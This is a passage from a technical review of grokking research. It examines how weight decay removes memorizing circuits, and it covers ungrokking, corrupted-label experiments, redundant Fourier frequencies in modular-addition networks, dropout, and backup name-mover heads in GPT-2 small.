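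Other simplifications matter for pruning. Summing the squared norms assumes that the circuits share no weights. The model treats decay as part of the loss, whereas AdamW applies it separately, so AdamW may not settle at the same minimum. The theorem also requires every circuit to produce the same training logits, so it excludes any circuit that contributes nothing to the logits on the training data.

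### Losing weight while the training loss stays near zero

A different theory does without circuits and follows all the weights at once. Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, analyzed training in the limit of very small steps and very weak decay. They write it as

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\nabla L(\theta) - \lambda\theta,$$

where L is the training loss, θ the full list of weights and λ the strength of the decay. They prove that training splits into two phases. At first the network moves almost as if there were no decay, until it reaches a set of points where the loss gradient is zero. After a time of order 1/λ, it drifts along that set in whichever direction reduces its norm fastest.

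*The Geometry of Grokking*, by Musat, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. If weight decay is weak enough, a network that starts with zero training loss stays arbitrarily close to the set of weights with zero loss. Near this set, the loss gradient is almost perpendicular to it, so the gradient pushes the network back toward the set but hardly moves it along the set. Weight decay therefore determines which way the network moves along the set.

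Musat's smallest example is a model with two weights that computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and trains on a single fact, 1 + 1 = 2. Any pair of weights that adds up to 2 fits this fact with zero loss. Training quickly moves the weights from (−1, 1) to about (0, 2), which gives the right answer for 1 + 1 but the wrong one for 3 + 1. Weight decay then moves them slowly along the zero-loss line to (1, 1), which reduces the squared norm from 4 to 2 and lets the model add any two numbers.

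On the one training example, the two weights are interchangeable, like the circuits in Theorem D.4. The output is directly proportional to each weight, so κ is 1 and both are equally efficient. The theorem then predicts equal weights, and the model ends up with them. The second weight shrinks by half as the first comes to produce half the output, and neither falls to zero.

Boursier and colleagues give an example closer to deletion. They generated a 20-by-20 table of numbers entirely from three patterns, then used half the entries to train a model with room for ten. The model soon fitted those entries using more patterns than it needed. Much later, all but three began to decay toward zero, and the remaining three approached the true ones. Each pattern in the model is the product of two sets of weights, so the squared norm it needs is proportional to its strength. The same is true in the case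 of κ = 2, where Theorem D.4 also predicts complete removal.

Musat simulated a two-layer network on addition modulo 37 to test whether the same drift could produce the rotation method. At every step, a formula set the second layer to the smallest weights that fitted the training data exactly, so training loss was zero throughout. The first layer moved to reduce the norm of the whole network. In five runs, test accuracy was no better than guessing for the first 500 steps and perfect after about 2,000, and the network came to represent the numbers as points on circles. Reducing the norm was therefore enough to produce the rotation method as well as to favor it.

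These theories require only that the training outputs stay the same as a component shrinks, whether or not it has a substitute. That could also be true of a circuit that no training input uses, so the theories give some support to the disuse reading.

The proofs do not cover the main grokking experiments, however. Musat assumes squared error, and Boursier and colleagues exclude classification tasks that a network can fit perfectly, because without weight decay the weights would keep growing and never converge. Both also assume vanishingly weak decay, whereas Nanda and colleagues used a coefficient of 1 with AdamW. Boursier and colleagues add that their theorem doesn't guarantee better test performance. A smaller norm often goes with better generalization, but that link is a separate assumption.

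Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, give the loss gradient a more active part. Weight decay prevents the outputs from matching their targets exactly, so a small error remains even after training accuracy reaches 100 percent. For a network with one hidden layer, the fraction of a target pattern that remains as error is

$$\frac{2\lambda}{\Lambda + 2\lambda}.$$

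Here Λ measures how easily changes in the weights can adjust the output along that pattern, and λ is a rescaled decay coefficient. If Λ is 98 times λ, 2 percent of the pattern is missing. If it is only twice λ, half is missing. The larger error in poorly represented patterns keeps pushing the network to develop features for them, while decay opposes the growth of those features. Because decay creates this error, the gradient continues to build the generalizing circuit long after the network has fitted its training data.

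The theory predicts a delay inversely proportional to the product of the learning rate and the decay coefficient. Pracher and colleagues found this relationship in a large grid of small networks trained on addition modulo 23 and in a grid of transformers. They note that linear models, which learn no new features, can show the same timing, so the delay alone does not confirm the mechanism. The derivation also assumes squared error and tracks one pattern at a time.

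### Does the falling norm drive the change?

The weight norm often falls in grokking runs. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) tracked the weights in 20 runs, 14 of which had a real delay between memorizing and generalizing. It reports that the norm was lower at generalization than at memorization in all 14. The speed at which the norm fell predicted when the network would generalize, but the norm's size when the network finished memorizing did not.

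We would expect this correlation if decay drives the replacement, but the causation could also run the other way. The weights may be able to shrink because the network has already found the general rule. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) raises this possibility and adds a third factor, the effective learning rate, which is the size of each update relative to the weights. When the weights shrink, an update of the same size changes the network more. In the paper's experiments, networks held at a fixed norm generalized quickly and consistently, while networks with a changing norm did so only under strong decay.

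That result weakens the case that a falling norm causes grokking. It is less of a problem for the efficiency explanation, because a network with a fixed norm still gets larger logits by using more of that norm for the more efficient circuit. Grokking without any weight decay is harder to explain by efficiency, and Varma and colleagues call it the biggest limitation of their account.

AdamW applies the gradient and the decay separately, so one can also measure directly how much each moves the weights. Xu (2026) did this in *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* for two small transformers. One learned to track how deeply brackets are nested (the Dyck task) from 50 training sequences. The other learned to translate commands such as "jump left twice" into actions (the SCAN task) from 2,048 examples. Every run with a decay coefficient of 1 grokked, and no run without decay did.

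Xu took the five most recent updates to the attention weights, found the single direction that accounted for most of the movement, and measured how much of the movement along it came from the gradient and how much from weight decay. Before grokking, the gradient supplied 97.6 percent of the squared movement on the Dyck task and 88.7 percent on SCAN. At grokking, its share fell to 5.3 and 0.2 percent, and decay supplied the rest. The two also pushed the same way along this direction, whereas they opposed each other along less prominent ones. This agrees with the idea that decay becomes the main source of movement once the network fits the training data.

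The switch lasted on SCAN, where the gradient's share was still only 2 percent late in training, but reversed on Dyck, where it had returned to 87 percent. Xu attributes the difference to spare capacity, since the SCAN network is large for its task and has more weight that it can lose without harm.

The Dyck network also needed the direction that decay was shrinking. When Xu removed it from the attention weights, together with the second most prominent direction, accuracy fell by about 58 percentage points. Removing random pairs of directions had no effect. Decay can therefore change weights that the network depends on, and such a change does not necessarily mean that a circuit is being removed.

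Late in training, a linear formula became less accurate at predicting nesting depth from the Dyck network's internal values, but a small neural network could still recover the depth almost perfectly. When Xu continued training without weight decay, the linear formula worked well again and test accuracy stayed at 97 percent. Decay had changed how the network stored the depth without erasing it. Xu did not isolate a memorizing circuit in either network, so the measurements cannot show how much of the weight that decay removed had belonged to such a circuit.

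## Does removal depend on another circuit covering the same inputs?

In an ordinary grokking run, the memorizing circuit disappears while a more efficient circuit gives the same answers on the training pairs. Experimenters can change which circuit is more efficient, or whether both give the same answers. When the training set is small enough, memorizing is more efficient than the general rule, so the general circuit disappears instead. If some training labels are wrong, the general circuit can't produce them, so it can't replace the memorized answers for those examples.

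### Making memorization the cheaper option

Varma and colleagues reversed the circuits' relative efficiency in networks that could already add modulo 113. They trained each network on all 12,769 pairs until it generalized perfectly, then continued training it on a small subset. They used seven subset sizes, from 390 to 1,494 pairs (3 to 12 percent of the table), with ten runs at each size. Each subset contained no new examples, and the rotation circuit already answered every pair in it correctly.

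With the larger subsets, the networks kept adding correctly. With the smallest, test accuracy fell from 100 percent to almost zero, while accuracy on the remaining training pairs stayed perfect. Varma and colleagues call this reversal ungrokking. They describe it as a special case of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill while it trains on something new. Here, though, there was nothing new to learn, and no remaining example contradicted the rule.

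Their explanation is that storing a few hundred answers takes less weight norm than the rotation circuit. When the second stage begins, the network still depends on the rotation circuit because nothing else in it fits the remaining pairs. Stored answers then start to form, training shifts weight to them because they take less norm, and the rotation circuit declines. A circuit the network depends on can therefore still decline if a replacement with lower weight norm can form later.

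The efficiency account also predicts that the threshold should not depend on the strength of weight decay. The decay coefficient multiplies the penalty on both circuits, so changing it does not change which circuit has the smaller penalty. Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment with several decay strengths, and the curves of final test accuracy against subset size almost coincided. They also tried other modular arithmetic and permutation tasks, training for 100,000 further steps on each reduced set. Test accuracy again often fell to nearly zero, and for most of these tasks the threshold did not depend on decay strength.

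Ungrokking is hard to explain by disuse, even if "unused" covers any circuit that the network doesn't need. The networks in the earlier experiments could memorize several thousand pairs, so these networks could have memorized the training data at any of the seven subset sizes without using the rule. Disuse therefore doesn't explain why the rule survives on the larger subsets and vanishes on the smaller ones, but comparing the efficiency of the two circuits does.

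The change inside the network is more gradual than the drop in accuracy. Varma and colleagues estimated how much each circuit contributed to the correct logit at the end of the ungrokking runs. The ratio of the generalizing circuit's contribution to the memorizing circuit's rose steadily with the size of the subset, over six orders of magnitude. Accuracy depends only on which answer has the highest logit, so it can change abruptly when that ratio passes a threshold.

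### Near the critical dataset size

Varma and colleagues expected that when a network trains from scratch near the critical dataset size, where the two circuits are equally efficient, either one circuit would take over completely or the network would end up with a substantial amount of both. In the second case, which they call semi-grokking, test accuracy should rise late, as in grokking, but stop partway.

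To look for semi-grokking, they trained 200 networks, ten at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs. They chose sizes slightly above their estimate of the critical size because training becomes extremely slow as the dataset shrinks. They relied on chance differences between runs to produce some networks with an unusually inefficient rule or unusually efficient memorization. At least six of the 200 showed clear semi-grokking at the end of training, including one with 83 percent test accuracy.

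These mixtures may not have been permanent. Many other runs stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs and then generalized fully. One network with 1,532 training pairs reached about 55 percent test accuracy after 8 million epochs and stayed there for another 10 million. Its weight norm then dropped suddenly and its accuracy rose to 100 percent. Varma and colleagues suspect that the network had learned a more efficient version of the rule that took longer to learn. They guess that many of the semi-grokking runs would have generalized fully with more time.

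A network's history also affected the result. One network trained from scratch reached a test accuracy of about 0.7 with roughly 2,000 pairs, while networks that started with the rule and then trained on a subset ended at the same accuracy with only 800 to 1,000 pairs. The outcome therefore depends on more than the efficiency of the two circuits at a given dataset size. Varma and colleagues conclude that the concept of a critical dataset size is oversimplified, because the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits a network finds.

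In every ungrokking run, the network that began with the rule ended with a lower training loss than a network that began with random weights, so the randomly started networks had not reached the best available solution. Some of the gap in dataset size may come from unfinished training, but the comparison suggests that a substitute with lower loss can lead to cleanup only if training can build it.

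The networks that Nanda and colleagues trained on 20 percent of the pairs, about 2,550, failed to grok, but their memorizing circuits may have survived only because the substitute had not formed yet. These networks had more data than any of the semi-grokking runs, so the rule was probably the more efficient circuit. They ran for only 40,000 epochs, however, and the network with 1,532 pairs took 200 times as many to reach even middling accuracy.

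Decay strength affects this waiting time, even if it does not move the threshold. In *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, Verma (2026) trained 210 small transformers on half of the addition table modulo 97, using 13 decay strengths. Within the time allowed, almost none of the networks with a decay coefficient below about 0.016 grokked, while 90 to 100 percent did at coefficients between 0.1 and 2. Over that range, the time to generalize fell from 1,090 epochs to 83. This is consistent with the ungrokking result, because a network can run out of training time long before it settles.

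### Wrong labels that the rule cannot reproduce

Ungrokking changes how efficient the substitute circuit is, but both circuits can still answer every training pair. Corrupted labels change which training pairs the substitute can answer. The network needs a stored exception such as "100 + 50 = 12" to fit those labels, so both readings of the cleanup predict that the exception stays.

Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, tested this with addition modulo 97. Their network had a single layer of 500 neurons, each of which squares its input, and no attention layer. They trained it on half of all possible input pairs, about 4,700, and replaced the labels of 35 percent of these, about 1,650, with random answers. They used squared error as the loss instead of cross-entropy, trained for 2,000 steps with AdamW at a learning rate of 0.01, and varied the weight decay coefficient.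 Training accuracy in the table below measures agreement with the labels, including the wrong ones.

| Decay coefficient | Weight removed per step | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | What the network retains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Near 100% | Near 100% | The rule and the wrong labels |
| 5 | 5% | Between 70% and 90% | Near 100% | The rule and some of the wrong labels |
| 15 | 15% | About 65% | Near 100% | The rule |
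| 20 | 20% | Chance | Chance | Neither |

With no weight decay, the network both memorized the corrupted labels and learned the rule. With a weight decay coefficient of 15, it answered the corrupted pairs with their true sums, which counted as errors against the training labels. Its training accuracy was therefore 65 percent, the share of the training set with correct labels.

The network stored the exceptions before training removed them, so strong decay didn't simply prevent it from storing them. Doshi and colleagues report that training with regularization (methods such as weight decay that discourage overfitting) goes through two stages. The network first reaches high accuracy on both training and test data. It then unlearns the memorized labels, and training accuracy suddenly drops from 100 percent to roughly the share of correct labels. Training removed the exceptions even though no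 other circuit gave the same outputs.

They could also tell which neurons did the memorizing. Neurons that take part in the rule have weights that rise and fall in regular waves, so a Fourier transform of those weights has most of its size at one frequency. Doshi and colleagues measured this concentration with the inverse participation ratio,

$$\text{IPR} = \frac{\sum_k |\tilde u_k|^4}{\big(\sum_k |\tilde u_k|^2\big)^2},$$

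where ũ is the Fourier transform of a neuron's weights. The ratio is 1/97 if the weights are spread evenly over all frequencies and much higher if they are concentrated in one. In the network without decay, the neurons fell into two groups, one with high ratios and one with low ratios.

Deleting neurons one at a time confirmed that the groups had different functions. Deleting those with the lowest ratios first reduced accuracy on the corrupted labels while test accuracy stayed high. Deleting those with the highest ratios first reduced test accuracy while the network continued to reproduce the corrupted labels. At a decay coefficient of 15, the low-ratio neurons had almost disappeared and most of the 500 neurons helped compute the rule, so the decay had in effect converted memorizing neurons into generalizing ones.

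In networks with little or no decay, the low-ratio neurons also canceled small unwanted terms that the rule's own neurons produced. These terms rarely changed an answer, but they affected the loss. Some of what looks like memorization in such a network therefore supports the rule, and when strong decay removes it, the network has to cancel those terms in another way.

The logits suggest that removal was a matter of degree. On corrupted training pairs, the networks gave high scores to both the true sum and the wrong label. Without decay, the wrong label scored higher. At a coefficient of 5 the two scores were about equal, which explains why the network reproduced only some of the labels. At 15 the network no longer reproduced the wrong label, but that label's score, though much lower, still stood out from those of the other wrong answers.

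These decay settings are extreme. At a coefficient of 5 and this learning rate, a weight without a gradient would halve about every 14 steps, compared with 693 steps in Nanda and colleagues' main run. Some of the exceptions still lasted through 2,000 steps, so gradients from the loss must have been continually offsetting the decay. At a coefficient of 15, the halving time is about four steps, and the gradients could no longer offset it.

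Doshi and colleagues found the same pattern in one-layer transformers and in deeper networks without attention, where stronger weight decay favored the rule over the exceptions. In both, only weight decay led the network to drop the exceptions completely. With cross-entropy, the loss used in most grokking experiments, the exceptions disappeared only in a narrow range of decay strengths. Just above that range, the network failed on both training and test data.

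### A rule hidden under memorized errors

In the more recent *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) used much weaker decay and more wrong labels. They trained networks with one hidden layer on half the addition table modulo 113 and corrupted up to 80 percent of the training labels. At 80 percent, only about 1,280 of the 6,380 training pairs had the right answer. They varied the hidden layer's width from 17 to 4,097 neurons and trained for 200,000 epochs, usually with a decay coefficient of 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.001.

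Wide enough networks fitted all the labels, both correct and incorrect, even though weight decay at this rate would have shrunk a weight that received no gradient by a factor of about 500 million over the run.

At high noise levels, the networks often gave wrong answers on test pairs. Liu and Lu then filtered the weights, keeping only the strongest frequency in each neuron's output weights and the same frequency in its input weights. Even at 80 percent noise, the filtered network had near-perfect test accuracy. The discarded frequencies, used alone, mainly reproduced the wrong labels. The network had therefore learned to add, but the errors it had memorized interfered with its answers on test pairs.

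The filter selects the kind of wave that the known solution uses, so it could create some of the structure it appears to reveal. Liu and Lu also tested a change that selects no frequency. After training, they replaced each neuron's activation function, which sets negative values to zero, with squaring. The networks' test accuracy stayed the same or improved, while they reproduced fewer of the wrong labels. The rule survived this change better than the stored errors did, which supports the idea that the weights already contained the rule.

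Unlike Doshi and colleagues, Liu and Lu could not separate the two computations neuron by neuron. Deleting the neurons that seemed least useful for the rule improved test accuracy somewhat, but far less than filtering the frequencies did. They conclude that the rule is spread over many neurons that also help store errors. If so, decay could weaken one computation without removing its neurons, and counting the surviving neurons might not reveal the change.

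With stronger weight decay, a network needed more neurons to fit all the wrong labels. Narrower networks often answered corrupted pairs with the true sum, as the strongly decayed networks of Doshi and colleagues did. Liu and Lu argue that wider networks can separate the training examples by larger margins under the same limit on weight norm. At a given decay strength, a wide network can therefore fit exceptions that a narrow one does not, even though the rule covers the same inputs in both.

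### Decay strong enough to remove the rule

At a coefficient of 20, the network of Doshi and colleagues also lost the rule after learning it. Its test accuracy first rose to 100 percent while its training accuracy settled near 65 percent, as at a coefficient of 15. Both accuracies then fell to chance as the weights shrank toward zero. They call this forgetting. Nothing had replaced the rule, and the loss on the correctly labeled pairs rose as the rule disappeared.

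They saw forgetting only with squaring neurons, squared-error loss and an optimizer such as Adam that rescales its gradients. Their tentative explanation is that near the general solution, the gradient weakens especially quickly as the weights shrink, so it cannot offset strong weight decay. With ordinary gradient descent, they expect the gradient and the decay to balance.

The theory of Pracher and colleagues describes how decay can wear down a useful computation even when that balance exists. In their account, the error that remains after fitting increases Λ, the ease with which the network can adjust its output along one pattern, and decay reduces it. For a network with one hidden layer, the two effects balance at

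$$\Lambda_* = -\lambda + \sqrt{\lambda^2 + a y}.$$

Here λ is again the rescaled decay coefficient, y is the size of the pattern in the correct answers, and a measures how strongly the remaining error builds up Λ. A fraction 2λ/(Λ + 2λ) of the pattern stays missing. If ay is 1, the network produces 82 percent of the pattern at λ = 0.1, 17 percent at λ = 1 and 0.25 percent at λ = 10. In this model, decay never removes a useful pattern entirely. But the network gives correct answers on new inputs only if Λ exceeds some threshold, and strong decay can keep Λ below that threshold however long training lasts. At still higher decay, the network cannot fit its training data.

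Pracher and colleagues trained 7,560 small networks with different learning rates and decay coefficients, and classified each as memorizing, grokking, forgetting or failing to fit. Weak decay mostly produced memorization within the 24,000 steps allowed, moderate decay produced grokking, and stronger decay produced forgetting or failure to fit. Their neurons set negative inputs to zero instead of squaring them. Doshi and colleagues found no forgetting in networks with such neurons, so the two groups may not be describing exactly the same collapse.

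Transformers also have an upper limit on how much weight decay is useful. Verma found that at a decay coefficient of 10, all the attention heads, the parallel units that combine information from the inputs, collapsed into identical patterns and the network did not generalize.

Some of Verma's networks lost the rule at ordinary decay strengths, which is harder to explain. Verma trained five networks for 20,000 epochs at each decay coefficient. All five kept their generalization at 0.1, four at 0.5, three at 1 and four at 2. One network that Verma followed in detail had learned to add but ended with a test accuracy of 46 percent. Its training set had not shrunk, so this was not ungrokking as Varma and colleagues define it, and the rule should still have been the more efficient circuit. The groups are too small to establish a trend with decay strength, but the results suggest that a circuit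 can be lost over a long run even when it is more efficient than the alternative.

### Comparing a circuit's cost with the loss it prevents

The substitution reading, taken strictly, says that the loss gradient maintains any circuit without a substitute. The label-noise experiments contradict that. A weaker version fits them, and it follows from the same total of training loss and weight penalty that Varma and colleagues used. Suppose that training deletes a circuit and the rest of the network adjusts. Let N be the squared weight norm of the deleted circuit, S the squared norm that other circuits add to make up for it, and ΔL the increase in average training loss that remains afterwards. The deletion lowers the total if

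$$\frac{\alpha}{2}\,(N - S) > \Delta L,$$

where α is the strength of the decay.

With a perfect substitute, ΔL is zero and the condition becomes N > S, so the decay strength has no effect, as in the ungrokking experiments. If there is no substitute, S is zero and training removes the circuit only if α exceeds 2ΔL/N. The outcome then depends on the decay strength, as it did for the corrupted labels, where the exceptions lasted at a coefficient of 0, partly lasted at 5 and did not last at 15. The same condition applies to a circuit that no training input activates, since deleting it does not increase the loss.

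A circuit prevents less loss when another circuit gives the same answer. Suppose that for 100 + 50, the rule gives the true sum, 37, a logit 10 higher than any other answer's. If the label is 37, deleting a stored copy of the answer raises the loss on that pair to about 0.005. If the label is 12, deleting the stored exception raises it to about 10. The exception prevents roughly 2,000 times as much loss, so if it has the same norm as the copy, weight decay would have to be roughly 2,000 times stronger to make deleting it worthwhile. The rule could also grow a little to replace the copy, which would make the difference larger.

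The exception may also have a larger norm than a duplicate, because it has to outweigh the rule's lead for 37 to produce the label 12, while a duplicate only adds to that lead. Corrupted labels therefore don't isolate the effect of missing coverage, since the rule also favors a different answer. An exception might survive stronger weight decay on an input where the rule gave no answer.

AdamW does not minimize exactly this total. It rescales gradients so that a steady gradient moves a weight by about the learning rate at each step, whether the effect on the loss is large or small. Weight decay balances this movement when the weight is about 1/λ, where λ is the decay coefficient. This limit is 1 at the coefficient Nanda and colleagues used, 0.2 at a coefficient of 5, and 0.05 at 20. A circuit that depends on weights above the limit will weaken no matter how much it reduces the loss.

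## Is every duplicate removed?

A network that has learned modular addition appears to keep duplicates. Its rotation circuit uses several key frequencies, although any one of them alone ranks the correct answer first for every pair of inputs. Nanda and colleagues' main network kept five, and the others they trained with weight decay kept two to five. If training drops a circuit once a more efficient one gives the same answers, we might expect a single frequency to replace the rest.

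### Why one frequency does not replace the others

A frequency can rank the correct answer first and still be of little use, because the loss depends on how far the correct answer leads. At frequency k, its lead over an answer d places away is

$$1 - \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k d}{113}\right).$$

This is why frequency 14 alone barely separates 37 from 45 as the answer to 100 + 50. They are 8 places apart, and 14 × 8 is 112, one short of a full 113, so the lead is only 0.0015. With frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 at equal weight, it grows to

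$$0.0015 + 1.9904 + 0.1813 + 0.0139 + 1.4177 \approx 3.60.$$

Nearly all of the improvement comes from frequencies 35 and 52. The highest-scoring wrong answer is then 16 places from the correct answer and scores 2.41 lower.

Suppose a network uses only frequency 14 and multiplies it by 100. It answers every pair correctly but gives the correct answer a probability of only 22 percent, for a loss of 1.51, because several wrong answers score nearly as high. If it divides the same total strength equally among the five frequencies, the correct answer scores at least 48 higher than any wrong answer and the loss is nearly zero.

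Using more frequencies can also reduce the weight norm. In Varma and colleagues' model of efficiency, a circuit's squared norm is proportional to its strength raised to the power 2/κ. The last column of the table applies this model to each frequency as a separate circuit, with κ = 3.

| Frequencies, equally weighted | Closest wrong answer | Lead over it, for a total strength of 100 | Squared norm needed for a given lead (five frequencies = 1) |
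|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 8 places away | 0.15 | 27 |
| 14, 35 | 16 places away | 2.2 | 5.7 |
| 14, 35, 52 | 48 places away | 18 | 1.6 |
| 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 | 16 places away | 48 | 1 |
| All 56 | All tied | 101 | 1.4 |

On these assumptions, five frequencies need less weight than either one or all 56. The exact figures depend on κ, which nobody has measured for these networks. With κ = 2, all 56 would need the least weight. In both cases, a single frequency needs by far the most weight.

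The key frequencies are therefore not duplicates. They all score the same answer highest but score the wrong answers differently, so each helps rule out wrong answers that the others score almost as high as the right one. The theorem that predicts that the most efficient circuit will replace the others doesn't apply to them, because it requires identical logits for every answer, including the wrong ones.

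Neurons that share a frequency can also look like copies. In Nanda and colleagues' main network, 44 neurons work mainly at frequency 14. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* explains why such neurons may all be useful. If neurons square their inputs, a neuron with frequency w and phase φ (its starting angle) adds to the logit for answer c an amount proportional to

$$\cos^2\!\Big(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big)\Big[\cos(w(a+b-c)) + 2\cos(wc+2\varphi) + \cos(w(a+b+c)+4\varphi)\Big].$$

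Only the first term in the brackets favors the correct answer. The other two are errors that depend on the phase. Across three neurons with phases of 0, 60 and 120 degrees, these errors cancel while the useful terms add. The factor in front of the brackets is another reason to use several frequencies. At frequency 14 with modulus 113, it falls to about 0.0002 when a and b differ by 4, so other frequencies have to supply the answer for those pairs.

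### Why most frequencies still die out

In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) tracked the frequencies in a small network without attention as it learned addition modulo 59 from 80 percent of the pairs. The random starting weights contained all 29 possible frequencies. Typically, three to five grew into clean circles and the rest decayed almost to zero.

Frequencies that started out strong were more likely to survive. Over repeated runs from ten different starting embeddings, the correlation between a frequency's initial strength and its survival rate was 0.85. When the researchers made one frequency much stronger than average before training, it survived nearly every time, and when they made it much weaker, it rarely did. Early growth also helped. A simple classifier using initial strength and early growth distinguished the frequencies that survived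 from those that didn't with 84 percent accuracy.

Weight decay limited how many frequencies survived. Without it, all of them survived and the network failed to generalize. Fewer survived as Ding and colleagues increased the decay, and more survived when the embedding was larger. They compare the frequencies to species competing for limited resources, although the equations they fitted to the frequencies' growth showed some pairs promoting each other's growth. After about 1,000 of the 30,000 training steps, the loss gradient on the embedding was close to zero, and weight decay accounted for most of the remaining change.

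*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* describes a similar competition inside each neuron, called a lottery-ticket process. The frequency with the largest initial strength and the best match between its input and output phases wins. But a frequency that loses in one neuron can win in another, and in a network with 512 neurons and a modulus of 23, all 11 possible frequencies survived. For a fixed number of neurons, the correct answer's lead over other answers was also largest when the network used every frequency with evenly spread phases. The number of surviving frequencies therefore seems to depend on the size of the network and the strength of the decay, not on the minimum needed to produce the right answers.

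One of Ding and colleagues' experiments suggests that trained networks keep some frequencies they don't need. When they removed all but one frequency from a trained network, it could not add. With two, the loss was still considerable, and with three it was close to zero. But when they trained a network that started with only the two frequencies that usually ended up strongest, it reached a loss of about 0.0000001 using just those two. They suspect that the usual third frequency is unnecessary and that training tends to produce redundant representations.

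But a frequency can be dispensable without being a duplicate. A third frequency may allow the same loss with smaller weights, as in the table above, but Ding and colleagues did not compare weight norms. In other trials, they started networks with only one frequency or two random ones and set the rest to zero. Training revived some of the zeroed frequencies, and the networks ended with at least three. The loss gradient would have done little to build these extra frequencies if they had only repeated existing ones.

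The frequencies that died out are weaker evidence about pruning than the memorizing circuit is. They began as random components of the starting weights, and most never became working circuits. Their decline mainly shows which partial solutions training develops, not what happens to a finished circuit once another can perform the same computation.

### How dropout rewards duplicates

Dropout is a training method that switches off a random selection of neurons at every step and scales up the rest to compensate. Dropout makes a duplicate useful even when the network could do without it if every neuron were active.

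Suppose a single neuron gives the correct answer a lead of 10 over each of the 112 wrong ones, and dropout switches off each neuron half the time. The lead is 0 on half the steps and 20 on the others, for an average loss of about 2.4. If two neurons each supply half the lead, both are off on only a quarter of the steps, and the average loss falls to about 1.2. With ten neurons it is about 0.12. Without dropout, all three arrangements would have the same loss, 0.005. Dropout therefore favors keeping copies that weight decay alone would not favor.

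Nanda and colleagues trained some networks with dropout instead of weight decay. The three networks in which dropout disabled 20 percent of neurons at each step grokked and ended with eight or nine key frequencies, compared with two to five under weight decay. Their embeddings were also much less concentrated in a few frequencies. Their Gini coefficient, which is 0 for an even spread and close to 1 for extreme concentration, was about 0.2, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 for networks trained with weight decay on various amounts of data.

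The researchers suggest two causes. Networks with dropout may need redundancy, or they may not have trained long enough, since they take much longer to grok. Some evidence supports the second explanation. The networks with eight or nine frequencies still had test losses between 0.2 and 0.45, so their solutions were far from finished. Three networks that dropped half of their neurons at each step kept only five to seven frequencies, and two of those had almost no test loss. If the need for redundancy were the main cause, we would expect heavier dropout to leave more frequencies.

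The extra frequencies may have survived because these runs also removed weight decay, which normally eliminates weak ones. Counting frequencies is also an indirect way to look for duplicates, because different frequencies aren't copies of each other. Dropout could also spread each frequency over more neurons, which the count would miss. To separate these effects, one would have to add dropout while keeping weight decay fixed, then delete neurons and measure how much of the circuit's computation the remaining neurons could do.

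### Backup heads in language models

The best-known candidates for surviving duplicates come from language models. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 144 attention heads. They used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Three heads, called name movers, do much of the copying of the correct name to the output. The researchers measured the model's performance by subtracting the logit for "John" from the logit for "Mary".

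When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers, this difference fell by only 5 percent, because other heads changed their behavior and made up for most of the loss. Some already had a different role in the task. Others, which they called backup name movers, became important only after the removal. Of the eight backup name movers, four also attended to the names in much the same way as the original three. Two heads that normally make the correct name less likely did so less strongly, and one began to make it more likely.

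Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured a somewhat larger drop on the same task. Removing the name movers reduced the difference by 0.28 from 2.57, or about 11 percent. Removing the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects, as we would expect of duplicates, since the model can lose either one but not both. *ObserverBench* (2026) also reproduced the backup effect by disabling whole groups of heads.

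To find backups, Gong and colleagues measured how much the effect of deleting each head grew after they removed the name movers. Ranked by this growth, a known backup scored above a randomly chosen other head 94 percent of the time. The best score based only on the intact model did so 67 percent of the time, and guessing would give 50 percent. The known backups no longer stood out when the researchers instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, so they were backups for these name movers in particular. Performance dropped sharply when the researchers removed the name movers but held the heads they had identified at their normal outputs, so those heads do compensate for the missing name movers.

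### What backups do while the original works

Gong and colleagues describe the backups as dormant in the intact model. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that such components are active all along and normally work against the ones they seem to replace.

Suppose one head adds 3 to the lead of the correct name and a second head subtracts 1 in response, leaving a lead of 2. Deleting the first head also stops the second from subtracting, so the lead falls by 2 instead of 3. No backup has taken over the first head's role, but the smaller drop looks the same as if one had added 1.

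To test this, Ahmad and colleagues varied the strength of a signal gradually instead of deleting it. They asked four larger language models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for a little over half of the total effect on the answer. The researchers moved these neurons in steps from their normal values toward the values they had on a matching statement with the opposite answer. They found that the contribution of a later component, r, closely followed a straight line:

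$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda.$$

Here λ is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the signal is absent and −1 when it is reversed. The first term is what the component contributes without the signal, and γ measures how it responds to the signal. A component with a negative γ works against the signal, and Ahmad and colleagues call it a counterweight.

Of the 81 later components tested, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those acted as counterweights. In one model, a neuron that normally lowered the correct answer's lead by 2.1 raised it by 3.9 when the signal was pushed far enough in the opposite direction. Lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the response at intermediate strengths fairly well. This is evidence against a backup that switches on only when the original fails, because such a backup's response would stay flat and then bend.

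The researchers then tested GPT-2 small on the task with names. Of the ten heads their intervention could reach, seven followed the same law, and all seven were counterweights. The other three did not fit, so the account may not cover every backup. The main experiment also used only one task and components selected because their weights were linked to words for truth or falsity, so the high share of counterweights may not hold elsewhere.

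The two accounts can describe the same head. Suppose a head would contribute 1 alone but has a γ of −0.9. In the intact model it contributes only 0.1 and looks dormant. When the signal disappears, it contributes the full 1 and looks like a backup. Gong and colleagues' method would pick it out, and Ahmad and colleagues would call it a counterweight. Such a head can do some of the original's job, but its response to the original means it also does something else.

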